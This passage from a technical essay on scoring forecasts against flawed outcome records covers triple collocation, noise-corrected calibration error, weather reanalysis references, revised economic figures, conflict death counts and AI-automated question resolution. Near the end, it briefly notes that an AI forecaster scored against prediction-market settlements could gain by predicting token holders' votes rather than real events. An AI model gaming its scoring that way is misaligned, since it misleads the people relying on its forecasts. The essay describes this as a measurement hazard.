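Majority voting makes every reader look better, because a case that two of the three readers miss counts as healthy. The model's estimates of the share of cases missed are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 points, because it estimates that only about 90 men (5.4%) have the condition.

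### Measured quantities

Triple collocation serves the same purpose for temperatures, rainfall and other measured quantities. It assumes that each of three sources reports a linear function of the truth plus a random error, and that the errors are unrelated to the truth and to one another. *Global soil moisture data fusion by Triple Collocation Analysis* describes it as one of the most widely used ways to evaluate satellite estimates of soil moisture without ground measurements.

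Any two sources then vary together only because both follow the truth. The part of source 1's variance that comes from the truth is Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / Cov(2,3), where Cov is the covariance, and the rest is error:

error variance of source 1 = Var(1) − Cov(1,2) × Cov(1,3) / Cov(2,3)

Suppose the true temperature has a variance of 4 and three thermometers each have an independent error with a variance of 1. Each thermometer's readings have a variance of 5 and each pair of thermometers has a covariance of 4, so the formula gives 5 − 4 × 4/4 = 1, the correct error variance. The corrected log score subtracts this error variance, ω².

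### Errors that sources share

All of these methods except the audit use disagreements between sources to estimate how often the record is wrong. If the sources make the same mistakes, the record looks more accurate than it is.

Suppose thermometers 1 and 2 stand beside the same warm wall, which causes half of each one's error variance. The covariance of their readings rises to 4.5. The formula then estimates their error variances at 0.5 each and the independent thermometer's at 1.44, although the true value is 1 for all three. A scorer using these estimates would wrongly trust thermometers 1 and 2 more than the independent one.

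*Enhancing the Australian Gridded Climate Dataset rainfall analysis using satellite data* compares several ways of combining satellite and rain gauge data. It warns that the best-scoring one may have done better partly because its errors were less independent of ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that also served as a reference. *A harmonized global gridded transpiration product based on collocation analysis*, which estimates how much water plants release, notes that real data often violate the assumptions of triple collocation and uses an extended method that allows some errors to be related.

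Yes/no records have the same weakness. Suppose three datasets all copy one news agency, which is wrong about 4% of events, and each dataset independently miscopies 1%. Dawid and Skene's method would treat the agency's version as the truth and estimate an error rate of 1%, however much data it had, when the real rate is about 4.9%. A scorer who corrected for a 1% error rate would conclude that events forecast at 90% by a calibrated forecaster happened only about 87% of the time.

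With four or more sources there are more counts than unknowns, so a scorer can test whether the model fits. The test can detect a pair of sources that agree more often than the model predicts, but not errors that every source shares, because then the data fit the model perfectly. With only three sources, the evidence may be ambiguous even when only some of them share errors. Walter and Irwig say that the second radiologist may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but that the results are also consistent with related errors by the first and third.

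### Noise-corrected ECE with several annotators

Hanada and Futami (October 2026) estimate the error rates from repeated labels and use them to correct the ECE. Their method replaces each annotator's answer, coded 0 or 1, with (answer − a)/(b − a), where a and b come from that annotator's error rates, then averages the results across annotators. In each bin, the scorer compares the average corrected answer with the average forecast.

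The average can give more weight to better annotators. For datasets A and B above, the weights that minimize the variance are about 81% for A and 19% for B. Adding B reduces the variance due to errors in the record by about a fifth compared with using A alone.

The correction requires only that an annotator's error rates depend on the truth and not on the forecast. Annotators may share errors if the scorer already knows a and b, but the independence of their errors matters when the scorer has to estimate a and b from the same labels.

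Hanada and Futami prove a limit on how far the corrected ECE can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − η, the difference is no more than

L·h + B·√(2(M log 2 + log(2/η))/n) + d

- **Binning.** L is how quickly the forecaster's calibration error can change as the forecast changes, and h is the width of the widest bin. Errors in opposite directions cancel if they share a bin. For example, someone who says 25% and 75% equally often about coin tosses has an ECE of 25 points, but a single bin containing all the forecasts would show zero.
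- **Chance.** M is the number of bins, n is the number of scored examples, and B is the average of 1/(b − a) across annotators.
- **Wrong error rates.** For one annotator, d is the larger of the mistakes in a and b, divided by the estimated gap. Assuming 3% flips instead of 5% gives 0.02/0.94, or 2.1 points. More scored examples do not reduce this term.

The bound describes the worst case. With ten bins, 10,000 examples, a gap of 0.9 and η = 5%, the chance term alone is about 5 points. The scorer can't calculate the whole bound, because d depends on the true error rates.

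Errors were much smaller in a simulation with the three annotators described earlier. Hanada and Futami tested three forecasters: one calibrated, one whose forecasts were systematically shifted (true ECE 9.0 points), and one whose forecasts were too low below 50% and too high above it (8.3 points). They ran each test 200 times with up to 8,000 examples. The estimated error rates worked almost as well as the true ones.

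| Average error in the corrected ECE, 8,000 examples | Half to estimate error rates, half to score | All examples for both |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated forecaster | 1.96 points | 1.34 points |
| Shifted forecaster | 0.75 points | 0.45 points |
| Forecaster too low below 50%, too high above | 0.62 points | 0.43 points |

Using the same examples twice is normally risky, but here it gave better results than splitting them, and Hanada and Futami prove a similar bound for it. The estimation error is largest for the calibrated forecaster because its true ECE is zero, so the estimate can only be too high. For the shifted forecaster, simple majority voting did nearly as well as the correction.

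### Recalibrating on a flawed record

Developers often adjust a model's probabilities after training to match the recorded outcomes. Correcting for errors in the record can keep this adjustment from making the model worse.

*Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, a thesis that Penso posted in August 2026, describes a noisy-label ECE that Penso, Frenkel and Goldberger published in 2024 for classifiers that choose among k categories. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other categories, the correction uses the same a and b as a multiple-choice test with errors in its answer key. If some categories are more easily confused than others, the scorer needs a table of the chance that each true category receives each label. Multiplying the table of predicted and recorded categories by the inverse of the table of chances recovers the true accuracy in each bin.

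Penso used this measure for temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. Penso chose T to minimize either the ordinary ECE or the corrected one, on medical images with 20% of the labels wrong. The table gives the ECE against the true labels, in points, for the ResNet-50 network, with the same number of predictions in each bin.

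| Images | Before adjustment | Adjusted on true labels | Adjusted on noisy labels | Adjusted on noisy labels, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.59 | 1.63 | 11.81 | 1.52 |
| Skin lesions | 3.51 | 1.98 | 18.75 | 3.04 |
| Colon tissue | 11.50 | 2.23 | 13.00 | 2.42 |

Without the correction, the adjustment made all three models worse. Wrong labels lowered the measured accuracy, so the models looked overconfident and the procedure chose too high a T. The corrected procedure almost matched the results with true labels, but Penso had given it the exact error rate.

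In a more realistic test, the true error rates were not supplied, and a procedure for training on noisy labels had to estimate them. This failed for the chest X-rays, where more than 60% of the images belong to one category, "no finding". With 5% of the labels wrong, the ECE was 12.8 points after correcting with the estimated rates, 5.9 after ignoring the errors, and 4.3 after correcting with the true rates. Penso says there is currently no reliable way to estimate these rates when the categories are so unequal in size. When Penso removed the "no finding" images, correcting with the estimated rates again gave a lower ECE than ignoring the errors (5.3 points compared with 5.9).

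Hanada and Futami use several labels for each example to avoid estimating error rates during training, but their method handles only yes/no outcomes. They tested it with six kinds of model on four public datasets about income, credit card default, mortgages and health care. Each example received labels from two, three or four simulated annotators. One of their adjustments, fixed-bin recalibration, replaces every forecast in a bin with the observed frequency in that bin. The table gives the ECE against the original labels, multiplied by 100.

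| Dataset | Before adjustment | Fixed-bin, uncorrected | Fixed-bin, corrected | Temperature, uncorrected | Temperature, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.58 | 9.17 | 0.80 | 12.22 | 3.00 |
| CreditDefault | 8.43 | 9.06 | 1.51 | 12.50 | 5.54 |
| HMDA | 6.44 | 11.39 | 0.79 | 15.33 | 4.44 |
| MEPS | 10.65 | 10.56 | 2.39 | 19.12 | 12.09 |

On ACSIncome, fixed-bin recalibration to the annotators' average answers raised the ECE from 6.58 to 9.17, while the corrected version lowered it to 0.80. On MEPS, corrected temperature scaling raised the ECE from 10.65 to 12.09. Temperature scaling can only move probabilities toward or away from 50%, so it can't repair forecasts that are all too high or all too low, which may explain the increase. Hanada and Futami guarantee only that the corrected method comes close to the best log score temperature scaling can achieve, which does not ensure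 a lower ECE.

The simulated annotators erred independently and at rates that depended only on the truth, as the theory requires. Hanada and Futami also tested the correction on real people's mistakes, using CIFAR-10N, a set of 50,000 small photographs, each labelled by three people. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and took the probabilities from CLIP, an AI model that matches images with text. They treated the dataset's original labels as the truth and did not use them in the correction.

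| ECE, multiplied by 100 | Against the original labels | Against the annotators' answers | Corrected ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adjustment | 2.13 | 2.83 | 2.44 |
| Fixed-bin, uncorrected | 4.35 | 0.45 | 4.70 |
| Fixed-bin, corrected | 0.47 | 4.29 | 0.48 |

Uncorrected recalibration cut the error against the annotators' answers from 2.83 to 0.45 but doubled the error against the original labels. A developer who had only the annotators' answers would have chosen it over the corrected version, whose error against the original labels was about one-ninth as large. The corrected ECE ranked the three versions correctly without using the original labels. It did so even though the researchers who collected the CIFAR-10N labels had found that people's mistakes depend on the image, which violates the method's assumptions. The violation may matter more on questions harder than sorting animals from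 vehicles.

When developers have only one label per example and no audit, *LWCal* (2026) proposes giving less weight to labels that contradict the model's own prediction, and using a more conservative method when contradictions are common. This reduces the influence of wrong labels. But because the method uses the model's predictions to assess the labels, it can't distinguish a confident mistake by the model from a wrong label, and may discount the examples that would reveal overconfidence.

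## Sources that disagree and figures that are revised

The corrections described so far work when errors in the recorded outcomes are random. Two careful sources can also disagree systematically, because they measure in different places, use different definitions or publish at different times. Such differences don't average out over many forecasts. They can favour one forecaster over another, and often no third source is good enough to settle which is right.

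Wind companies use seasonal forecasts of wind speed to estimate, months ahead, how much electricity their turbines will produce. Scorers usually check these forecasts against a reanalysis and treat it as free of error. Ramon Gamon (2022), in *High-quality observations for improved seasonal predictions*, collected measurements from 222 tall towers around the world and compared them with five global reanalyses. ERA5 came closest to the towers, but in some areas the reanalysis estimates were too far off to trust. The Brier score of the same seasonal forecasts depended strongly on the reference used, and changing the reference can change which forecasting system looks best.

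Ramon, Lledó and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainties in the observational reference*, tried two remedies. One was to use an ensemble reanalysis, a set of slightly different reconstructions of the same weather whose spread expresses their uncertainty. The other was to use scores that allow for errors in the reference, as Ferro's do. They report that both gridded references and those measured at a point can lead to an estimate of the true skill, and they warn against choosing one arbitrarily. An ensemble reanalysis helps only with errors that its members don't share, though, so it doesn't help when the model's grid smooths away a hill in every member.

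### Forecasts checked against their own analysis

Weather services commonly check forecasts against their own analysis, which they make by combining a short-range forecast with new observations. Where observations are scarce, the analysis stays close to that forecast. If the forecast overestimated the wind over the South Atlantic by 1 m/s, the analysis probably does too, so the forecast looks right when checked against it.

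Let f be the typical size of the forecast's error, c the typical size of the analysis's error, and ρ the correlation between them. Then

(measured error)² = f² + c² − 2ρfc

When ρ is zero, this is the sum of squares used earlier for instrument errors. When the errors are correlated, the forecast looks better than it is if c is less than 2ρf.

Bowler noticed that the Met Office's wind speed forecasts had smaller errors against its analysis than against weather balloons, even after subtracting the balloons' own error. Either the estimate of the balloons' error was too low, or the analysis and the forecasts shared errors. A model that assumed shared errors fitted the data with an analysis error of 0.6 m/s and a correlation between analysis and forecast errors of 0.83 at 12 hours, falling to 0.33 at 72 hours. Under that model, a 12-hour forecast with a true error of 1.2 m/s would have a measured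 error of only 0.78 m/s against the analysis, compared with the 2.0 m/s calculated earlier for uncorrected balloon readings. At 72 hours, a true error of 4 m/s would measure 3.84 m/s, so the distortion mostly affects short forecasts.

The ensemble seemed more accurate but less well calibrated when checked against the analysis, which fell outside the ensemble's range more often than the error-corrected balloon readings did. Even a slightly wrong analysis can fall outside a narrow ensemble.

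Yamaguchi, Lang and colleagues (2015), in *Observation‐based evaluation of ensemble reliability*, compared the spread of ECMWF's ensemble with its error, measured both against the analysis and against balloon temperatures and satellite measurements. Outside the tropics, the two methods disagreed about one-day forecasts but nearly agreed about five-day forecasts, as expected from Bowler's falling correlations. In the tropics, they generally disagreed. The observations also suggested that ECMWF's method of representing errors in its model can make the ensemble less reliable in the tropics, although it improves the spread elsewhere.

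AI systems that produce their own analyses make the problem worse, because their analyses can be blurry, and blurry analyses are easier to predict. In the extreme case, if an analysis always showed the seasonal average, a forecaster could get a perfect score by always predicting that average. *HealDA* (2026) reports that scoring a forecast against its own AI-made analysis can shift its apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours of lead time, about as much as the reported differences between recent AI systems. It recommends comparing all systems against one fixed reference made without machine learning.

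### A point and a grid box

Independent observations avoid shared errors but measure something slightly different from what the model predicts. A weather model gives one value for a grid box that may be 30 km wide, while a station measures the weather at one spot. This mismatch, called representativeness error, exists even if the instrument and the forecast are both perfect.

A reading can be representative for one purpose and not for another. Mittermaier and Stephenson (2015), in *Inherent Bounds on Forecast Accuracy due to Observation Uncertainty*, quote guidance that a routine station reading should typically represent an area up to 100 km around the station, but that local uses may need 10 km or less. They also found that British stations usually measure temperature ten minutes before the hour, whereas the models forecast for the hour itself. At Heathrow in June 2013, a perfect forecast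 of the temperature on the hour would have missed the recorded figure by 0.22 degrees on average, about twice the typical error of the thermometer. Part of this came from the daily cycle of warming and cooling, which a forecaster could allow for, but 0.13 degrees came from unpredictable changes within the hour.

The mismatch is larger for wind. Pinson and Hagedorn (2012), in *Verification of the ECMWF ensemble forecasts of wind speed*, scored ECMWF's ensemble for the winter of 2008–09 against both measurements from 633 European stations and ECMWF's own analysis. The analysis did not use wind measurements from land stations, so the two references were largely separate. Three-day forecasts had an average CRPS of 1.23 m/s against the stations, which was 0.32 m/s worse than against the analysis. In Denmark, the score for forecasts less than two days ahead was twice as bad against the stations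 as against the analysis.

Calibration also differed between the analysis and the station observations. At Thyborøn, on the Danish coast, the ensemble was well calibrated against the analysis but clearly less so against the station observations. At Cork airport the forecasts were too windy, perhaps because the model represented Cork as a point at sea. At Cap Béar, in the south of France, the model seemed to miss strong local winds.

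Instrument error can't explain much of this. Pinson and Hagedorn created 200 versions of the Danish and Irish readings by adding random errors of 0.5 m/s and a rounding error, and the reliability curves were almost identical. Adding the same random noise to the ensemble members, as in the perturbed-ensemble method, would not correct the forecasts for Cork, since the errors there usually have the same sign. Pinson and Hagedorn suggest recalibrating the forecasts separately for each station. They score forecasts at stations because users want to know about their own location, whatever scale the model can represent.

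At about 10% of stations, the CRPS was better against the station's observations than against the analysis. For most of these, Pinson and Hagedorn judged from plots that the forecasts really matched the station's observations better.

### AI weather models learn their reference

Many AI weather models are trained on ERA5, and researchers usually test them against it too. In *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway*, Chen, Uebbing and colleagues (2026) instead compared wind forecasts up to three days ahead with readings from 12 stations among the region's fjords and mountains between 2016 and 2022. GraphCast and FourCastNet 3 are AI models trained on ERA5, and HRES is ECMWF's physics-based high-resolution forecast.

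| Typical error (root mean square), m/s | Against ERA5 | Against stations |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 1.14 | 2.94 |
| FourCastNet 3 | 1.24 | 2.96 |
| HRES | 1.31 | 2.89 |

HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against the stations. ERA5 differs from the stations by 2.71 m/s, so most of each model's error against the stations is an error that ERA5 makes too. If a model's departures from ERA5 were unrelated to ERA5's own errors, its squared error against the stations would equal its squared error against ERA5 plus ERA5's squared error against the stations. For GraphCast this gives an error of √(1.14² + 2.71²) = 2.94 m/s, which is what Chen and colleagues measured. For HRES it gives 3.01 m/s, but the measured error was 2.89 m/s. Some of HRES's departures from ERA5 were therefore probably improvements that were scored as errors against ERA5. The calculation is approximate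 because the figures are averages across stations and the ERA5 comparison used fewer readings.

The differences between the models at the stations are small, and when Chen and colleagues resampled the stations, only the gap between FourCastNet 3 and HRES was statistically significant. This is better evidence that GraphCast's lead when scored against ERA5 didn't carry over to the stations than that HRES is the better forecast.

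Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution probabilistic data-driven weather modeling with a stretched grid*, trained an AI ensemble on gridded data, with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries. At weather stations, its CRPS was 13% better for temperature and 10% better for air pressure than that of the regional physics-based ensemble. The differences for wind and rain were smaller.

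ERA5 also contains errors. According to *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026), quality control usually rejects certain observations, but when ERA5 includes them, its temperature makes a physically unrealistic jump. A model that correctly predicted no jump would be penalized when scored against ERA5.

### Half the heat records disappear

The choice of reference matters most for extreme events. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, scored forecasts of record-breaking heat over land in 2022. They counted a case as a record if the temperature exceeded ERA5's highest value for that place, month and hour between 1979 and 2017. ERA5 had 622,799 records and ECMWF's operational analysis had 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The operational analysis therefore lacks about half of ERA5's records,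 and ERA5 lacks 60% of the operational analysis's records.

Some of the disagreement comes from resolution. The operational analysis has a finer grid than ERA5 and shows many more records in mountains and along coasts. Because the thresholds for both datasets come from ERA5, the operational analysis also shows extra records wherever it is warmer than ERA5.

Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, both adjusted to the operational analysis during training. The table compares the AI ensembles' Brier scores for heat records with those of the physics-based ensemble for each reference.

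| Reference | Three days ahead | Three and a half days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | AI better, by 24% and 21% | AI better |
| ERA5 | physics-based better | AI better |
| 5,778 weather stations | AI better, by 10% and 7% | AI better, by 19% and 16% |

GenCast, an AI weather model, was trained only on the ERA5 reanalysis. Its forecasts for 2020 clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5, but they were the worst of the models compared when scored against the operational analysis. A comparison scored against a single gridded dataset therefore partly measures which models were trained on that dataset.

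The station results are the best evidence that the newer AI ensembles are better, because neither model trained directly on the stations. The results aren't fully independent, since both gridded datasets use station readings. They also show how much representativeness error matters. In the operational analysis, every member of WeatherNext 2's ensemble was below the record value for 9–17% of records, but at stations this happened for about half of the records with both AI ensembles.

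Wessel and colleagues also tried a version of Ferro's corrected Brier score that treats the disagreement between the two datasets as random misclassification. They estimated the error rates separately for each month and for ten bands of forecast probability. The AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset the researchers took as the truth.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds, because the estimated error rates seem to miss part of the disagreement between the operational analysis and ERA5. If the rates were exactly right, scoring against the operational analysis and correcting towards ERA5 would give the same result as scoring against ERA5 directly. But for records three days ahead, the ordinary score against ERA5 favoured the physics-based ensemble and the corrected score didn't. A likely reason is that most forecasts of such rare events fall in the lowest band, below 10%, where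 a single pair of rates covers both plains and mountains. The AI ensembles gave higher probabilities than the physics-based one to records that appear only in the operational analysis, so the errors in the recorded outcomes depended on the forecast in a way that averaging over the band would hide. Wessel and colleagues note that this version of the score is not proper, and that it is unreliable when the gap between the error rates is below 0.05.

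### Economic figures that change

In April 2012 the UK's Office for National Statistics estimated that the economy had shrunk by 0.2% in the first three months of the year. It had also shrunk in the previous quarter, and two falls in a row are usually defined as a recession. In June 2013 the office revised the first-quarter figure to zero, so the period no longer met that definition. A forecaster who had given a fall a 20% chance would have a Brier score of 0.64 on the first estimate and 0.04 on the revised one. One who had said 70% would score 0.09 and then 0.49.

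Applying weather forecasters' corrections for thermometer error to a first estimate can make a calibration assessment worse. In the 1980s the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro distinguished between revisions that are noise and revisions that are news. With noise, the first estimate is the truth plus a random error, like a thermometer reading. With news, the first estimate is the agency's best forecast of the truth, and the revision adds information that the agency didn't have at the time. They found that revisions to estimates of US output were mostly news.

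The two kinds of revision distort calibration in opposite directions. Suppose a calibrated forecaster predicts the final growth figure with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and revisions have a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

| Type of revision | Spread of first estimates around the forecast | How often the first estimate shows growth when the forecast chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 90% |
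| Noise | 1.17 | 86.4% |
| News | 0.80 | 94.5% |

When revisions correct noise, first estimates vary more than the truth. When revisions add news, first estimates vary less than the truth, because the agency's cautious best guess leaves out whatever it doesn't know yet. The same calibrated forecaster therefore looks overconfident with noise and underconfident with news. If a scorer assumed noise and widened the forecast to allow for it, the 90% forecast would become 86.4%. If the revisions were actually news, this would nearly double the forecaster's apparent error, from 4.5 points to 8.1.

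Past revisions can show whether an agency's revisions are noise (corrections of measurement error) or news (new information). If they are noise, unusually high first estimates tend to come down later. If they are news, the first estimate doesn't predict the direction of the revision. Real revisions are usually a mixture, and the mixture can change when an agency changes its methods.

Some revisions come from a change in definition. In 2013 the US started to count spending on research and development as investment, which raised its past GDP figures without any new information about what companies had done. The answer to a question about the level of GDP could change as a result.

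### Two counts of war deaths

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) counts deaths in organised violence and includes a conflict only if it kills at least 25 people in a year. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) records political violence more broadly and has no such minimum. UCDP counted nearly 160,000 deaths worldwide in 2024, while ACLED counted about 233,000 over roughly the same twelve months. A forecasting question on whether more than 200,000 people would die in armed conflict would therefore resolve as no with UCDP and as yes with ACLED.

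There is no fixed conversion between UCDP's and ACLED's counts, and UCDP's is not always lower. UCDP counted more than 100,000 battle deaths in Ethiopia in 2022, far more than ACLED did. The true number may also lie outside the range between the two counts, because both organisations rely heavily on published reports and can miss the same deaths.

Forecasters tend to learn how their source records outcomes. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, predicts deaths as UCDP counts them, while ACLED's own system predicts the events that ACLED records. Scoring both systems against either dataset would favor the one designed to predict it.

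### Which figure to score against

The question writer can name a source and a release date in advance, for example the first official estimate of quarterly growth. Forecasters then know what they are predicting, and nobody can pick a convenient reference after seeing the results. The release date matters as much as the source, because ACLED keeps updating its past entries and UCDP publishes provisional monthly data before its checked annual release. Prediction markets settle bets in a similar way, though traders still dispute the wording. Fixing the source and date in advance doesn't correct for differences between the source and the truth, and it favours models trained on that source.

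A scorer can instead score forecasts against each source and report all the results, as Wessel and colleagues did for heat records. If one forecaster wins against every source, the win doesn't depend on which of them the scorer chose, although it could still depend on a mistake they all share. If the winner changes, as it did with ERA5, the scorer should tell readers.

Averaging the scores is a mistake. The question about 200,000 war deaths resolves to no under UCDP and yes under ACLED. A forecaster who knew both results in advance would get the best possible average Brier score, 0.25, by saying 50%, and someone who knew nothing and said 50% would get the same score. Asking a separate question for each dataset avoids the problem.

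With enough sources, a scorer can try to estimate the truth using the methods for finding error rates from several sources. This requires the sources to measure the same thing and not to share errors. These conditions are most plausible for quantities with one definition, such as economic growth, which statisticians can measure through spending or income. They are least plausible for war deaths. The average of the UCDP and ACLED figures, about 196,500, would resolve the question as no, but it fits neither source's definition. The estimate also depends on the scorer's statistical model, so forecasters need to see that model before they forecast.

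For most contests, it is best to name one source and one release for the official score and to publish scores against the other sources as a check. Combining the sources to estimate the true value is worthwhile mainly when the scorer can test the estimate against a careful audit.

### Can the named source be wrong?

Many forecasters would say that once a question names its source, that source's record can't be wrong. If the question asks whether ACLED will record more than 200,000 deaths, the true answer is whatever ACLED records, so a = 0 and b = 1 in the notation used earlier. Forecasters accepted those terms when they answered, so it would be unfair to mark them down for correctly predicting what ACLED would record. Some quantities are also largely defined by convention. GDP exists only as the result of accounting rules, and a bond trader who wants to know how the market will react to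 the first estimate doesn't need a revision published a year later.

The objection to scoring forecasts against a named source is that most people who use forecasts don't care what the source records. A relief agency needs to know how many people are in danger, and a wind farm needs to know the wind at its turbines. In the Norwegian data, ERA5's winds were 0.89 m/s too low on average. If a forecaster gives a 33% chance that ERA5 will show more than 11 m/s, with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the most likely figure for ERA5 is about 10.1 m/s. Correcting for the average bias makes the most likely wind at the station 11 m/s, so the real chance of exceeding 11 m/s is about 50%. A ferry operator who relies on the forecast can therefore sail too often, even if the forecast is perfectly calibrated against ERA5.

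A forecaster who was asked about a particular source should be scored against that source. But good calibration against ACLED or ERA5 doesn't by itself show good calibration about wars or weather. That requires specific evidence about how the source relates to the world. For example, ERA5's average bias across 12 Norwegian stations is little evidence of how well it matches the wind at a turbine in Denmark. Where a better measurement of what users need exists, such as the wind farm's own anemometer, the simplest solution is to name that as the source.

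## AI forecasters graded on resolved questions

Naming a source in advance works well for questions about a death toll or a growth figure, because anyone can look the number up. Researchers also test AI forecasters on questions that no published number settles, such as whether a company will file to go public by March or whether a government will sign an agreement by summer. For these, someone has to read the evidence, compare it with the wording of the question and record a yes or no. Forecasts are graded against that recorded answer, which can be wrong in several ways.

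Suppose a question asks whether two warring countries will agree to a ceasefire before 1 July. On 28 June both leaders announce a deal, on 30 June their negotiators are still arguing over the text, and on 3 July the shooting stops. If the question writer never said whether an announcement counts, two careful resolvers can give different answers without either making a mistake. If the writer required a signed agreement, the answer is no, but a resolver who reads only the headlines of 28 June will wrongly resolve it as yes. The organisers may annul the question, which removes it from everyone's score. On a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if the event happens, whoever is about to lose money has a reason to dispute the answer.

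### Resolvers that search the web

Resolving questions by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly use AI models with web access to do it. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs two-week contests of about 60 questions in which software both writes and resolves the questions, and it expects the results to be slightly noisier than those of its main tournaments. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues used Perplexity, an AI search service, to check the answers to 2,621 questions they had generated from news articles. They estimated its error rate at below 5%, or at most 131 wrong answers.

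*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) provides a more detailed measurement. AI agents wrote 1,499 questions in autumn 2025 and resolved them in January 2026. Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, averaging 13 minutes each.

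The expert disagreed with the automated record on four questions. One yes should have been a no, one no should have been a yes, and two questions should have been annulled. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. About 70% of the questions resolved as no, so one false yes suggests that a, in the notation used earlier, is around 1.4%. One missed yes among the remaining 30 or so questions suggests that b is around 97%. Each of these two estimates is based on a single error, so the evidence for both is very weak.

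Missed annulments are probably the resolver's most consistent fault. The Gemini agents alone would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, because they tended to trust search snippets without checking that the question allowed the source. The tiebreaking agent annulled five. Based on the expert's sample, about 3.9% of the questions, or 58, should have been annulled, so roughly 50 were wrongly resolved yes or no.

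Adding agents helps only if they make different mistakes. The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. If their errors were independent, each would be wrong about 3% of the time and a majority only about 0.3% of the time. The expert found two wrong yes/no answers in 100, which would be unlikely at that rate. The tiebreaker may have introduced some of the errors, but there is also direct evidence that the agents' answers are not independent. The two agents with the same instructions disagreed with each other on 70 questions, while each disagreed with the third on 100 or more.

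The same model can also be both forecaster and resolver. Gemini 3 Pro had the best Brier score on these questions, 0.134 compared with 0.149 for OpenAI's GPT-5. A model may interpret a vague criterion the same way when it forecasts a question and when it resolves it. A weather service's analysis can similarly share errors with its forecasts. Here the effect is probably small. One wrong resolution changes the difference between two forecasters' squared errors on that question by twice the gap between their forecasts. If 2 in 100 questions were resolved wrongly and the two models' forecasts differed by 10 percentage points on those questions, the difference between their Brier scores could shift by at most 0.004, compared with the observed difference of 0.015.

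### Settlements that traders dispute

Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles many of its questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an answer, anyone can challenge it by putting up money, and if the challenges continue, holders of UMA's digital token vote. Two settlements from 2025 show different ways this process can produce a doubtful record.

In March 2025, Polymarket traders had bet about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April. The market settled as yes, although no agreement existed when token holders voted on the outcome and the two countries signed one only on 30 April. A single large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes through three accounts. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but gave no refunds. A forecaster who had given the deal a 3% chance was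 right, but would have a Brier score of 0.94 under the recorded outcome instead of 0.0009 under the true one, and a log score of 3.51 instead of 0.03.

The other market asked whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025, and traders put more than $200 million into it. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news outlets called a suit. After repeated challenges, the market settled as no. It is hard to call this answer wrong because the dispute was about definitions rather than facts, as it was with the online comments that split ten careful readers.

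Disputes like these are one reason Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that prediction markets' resolution criteria are prone to gaming. When an AI system is scored against market settlements, its score depends on the results of such votes, so a model that predicts how token holders will vote can outscore one that correctly forecasts events.

### What annulled questions take with them

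Annulling doubtful questions keeps wrong answers out of the record, but it also changes which questions remain. Bosse and colleagues put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%, and Metaculus annulled 30 of 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters.

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 30% chance, and 300 of them happen. Doubts about how to resolve a question often arise because something happened that may or may not count, so suppose the organisers annul 15% of the questions whose true answer is yes and 5% of those whose true answer is no, or 8% overall. That leaves 255 yeses and 665 noes, so the events appear to happen 27.7% of the time.

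In general, if g₁ is the chance that the organisers annul a question whose true answer is yes, and g₀ the chance when the true answer is no, then

odds among remaining questions = true odds × (1 − g₁)/(1 − g₀)

With these rates the factor is 0.895 at every forecast level.

| Forecast (calibrated) | Frequency among remaining questions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% |
| 30% | 27.7% |
| 50% | 47.2% |
| 90% | 89.0% |

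The forecaster seems to overestimate every probability, especially in the middle of the range. If the organisers more often annulled questions whose true answer was "no", the forecaster would seem to underestimate every probability. The correction based on a and b can't fix this, because the remaining answers are all right. A scorer would need g₁ and g₀, and to estimate them someone would have to decide the true answers to the annulled questions. Those questions were often annulled because their answers were hard to decide.

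Annulment can also depend on events that affect the answer. One of the three questions that Bosse and colleagues' expert annulled had lost its data source when a US government shutdown stopped data collection. If a shutdown also makes a rise in unemployment more likely, dropping the affected questions removes a larger share of the yeses than of the noes. A forecaster who wants to look calibrated would therefore forecast the chance of a yes *given that the question resolves*, but someone planning for a recession needs to know the chance of a rise in unemployment whether or not the question resolves.

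The share of annulled questions varies even within one tournament. In spring 2026, Metaculus put 100 of the 327 questions to professional forecasters as well as to bots. It annulled one of those 100, but 29 of the 227 that only bots answered. Metaculus chose the professionals' questions largely at random, and the difference is too large to be chance. One possible explanation is that the professionals, who had three days and a comment section, got unclear wording fixed in time.

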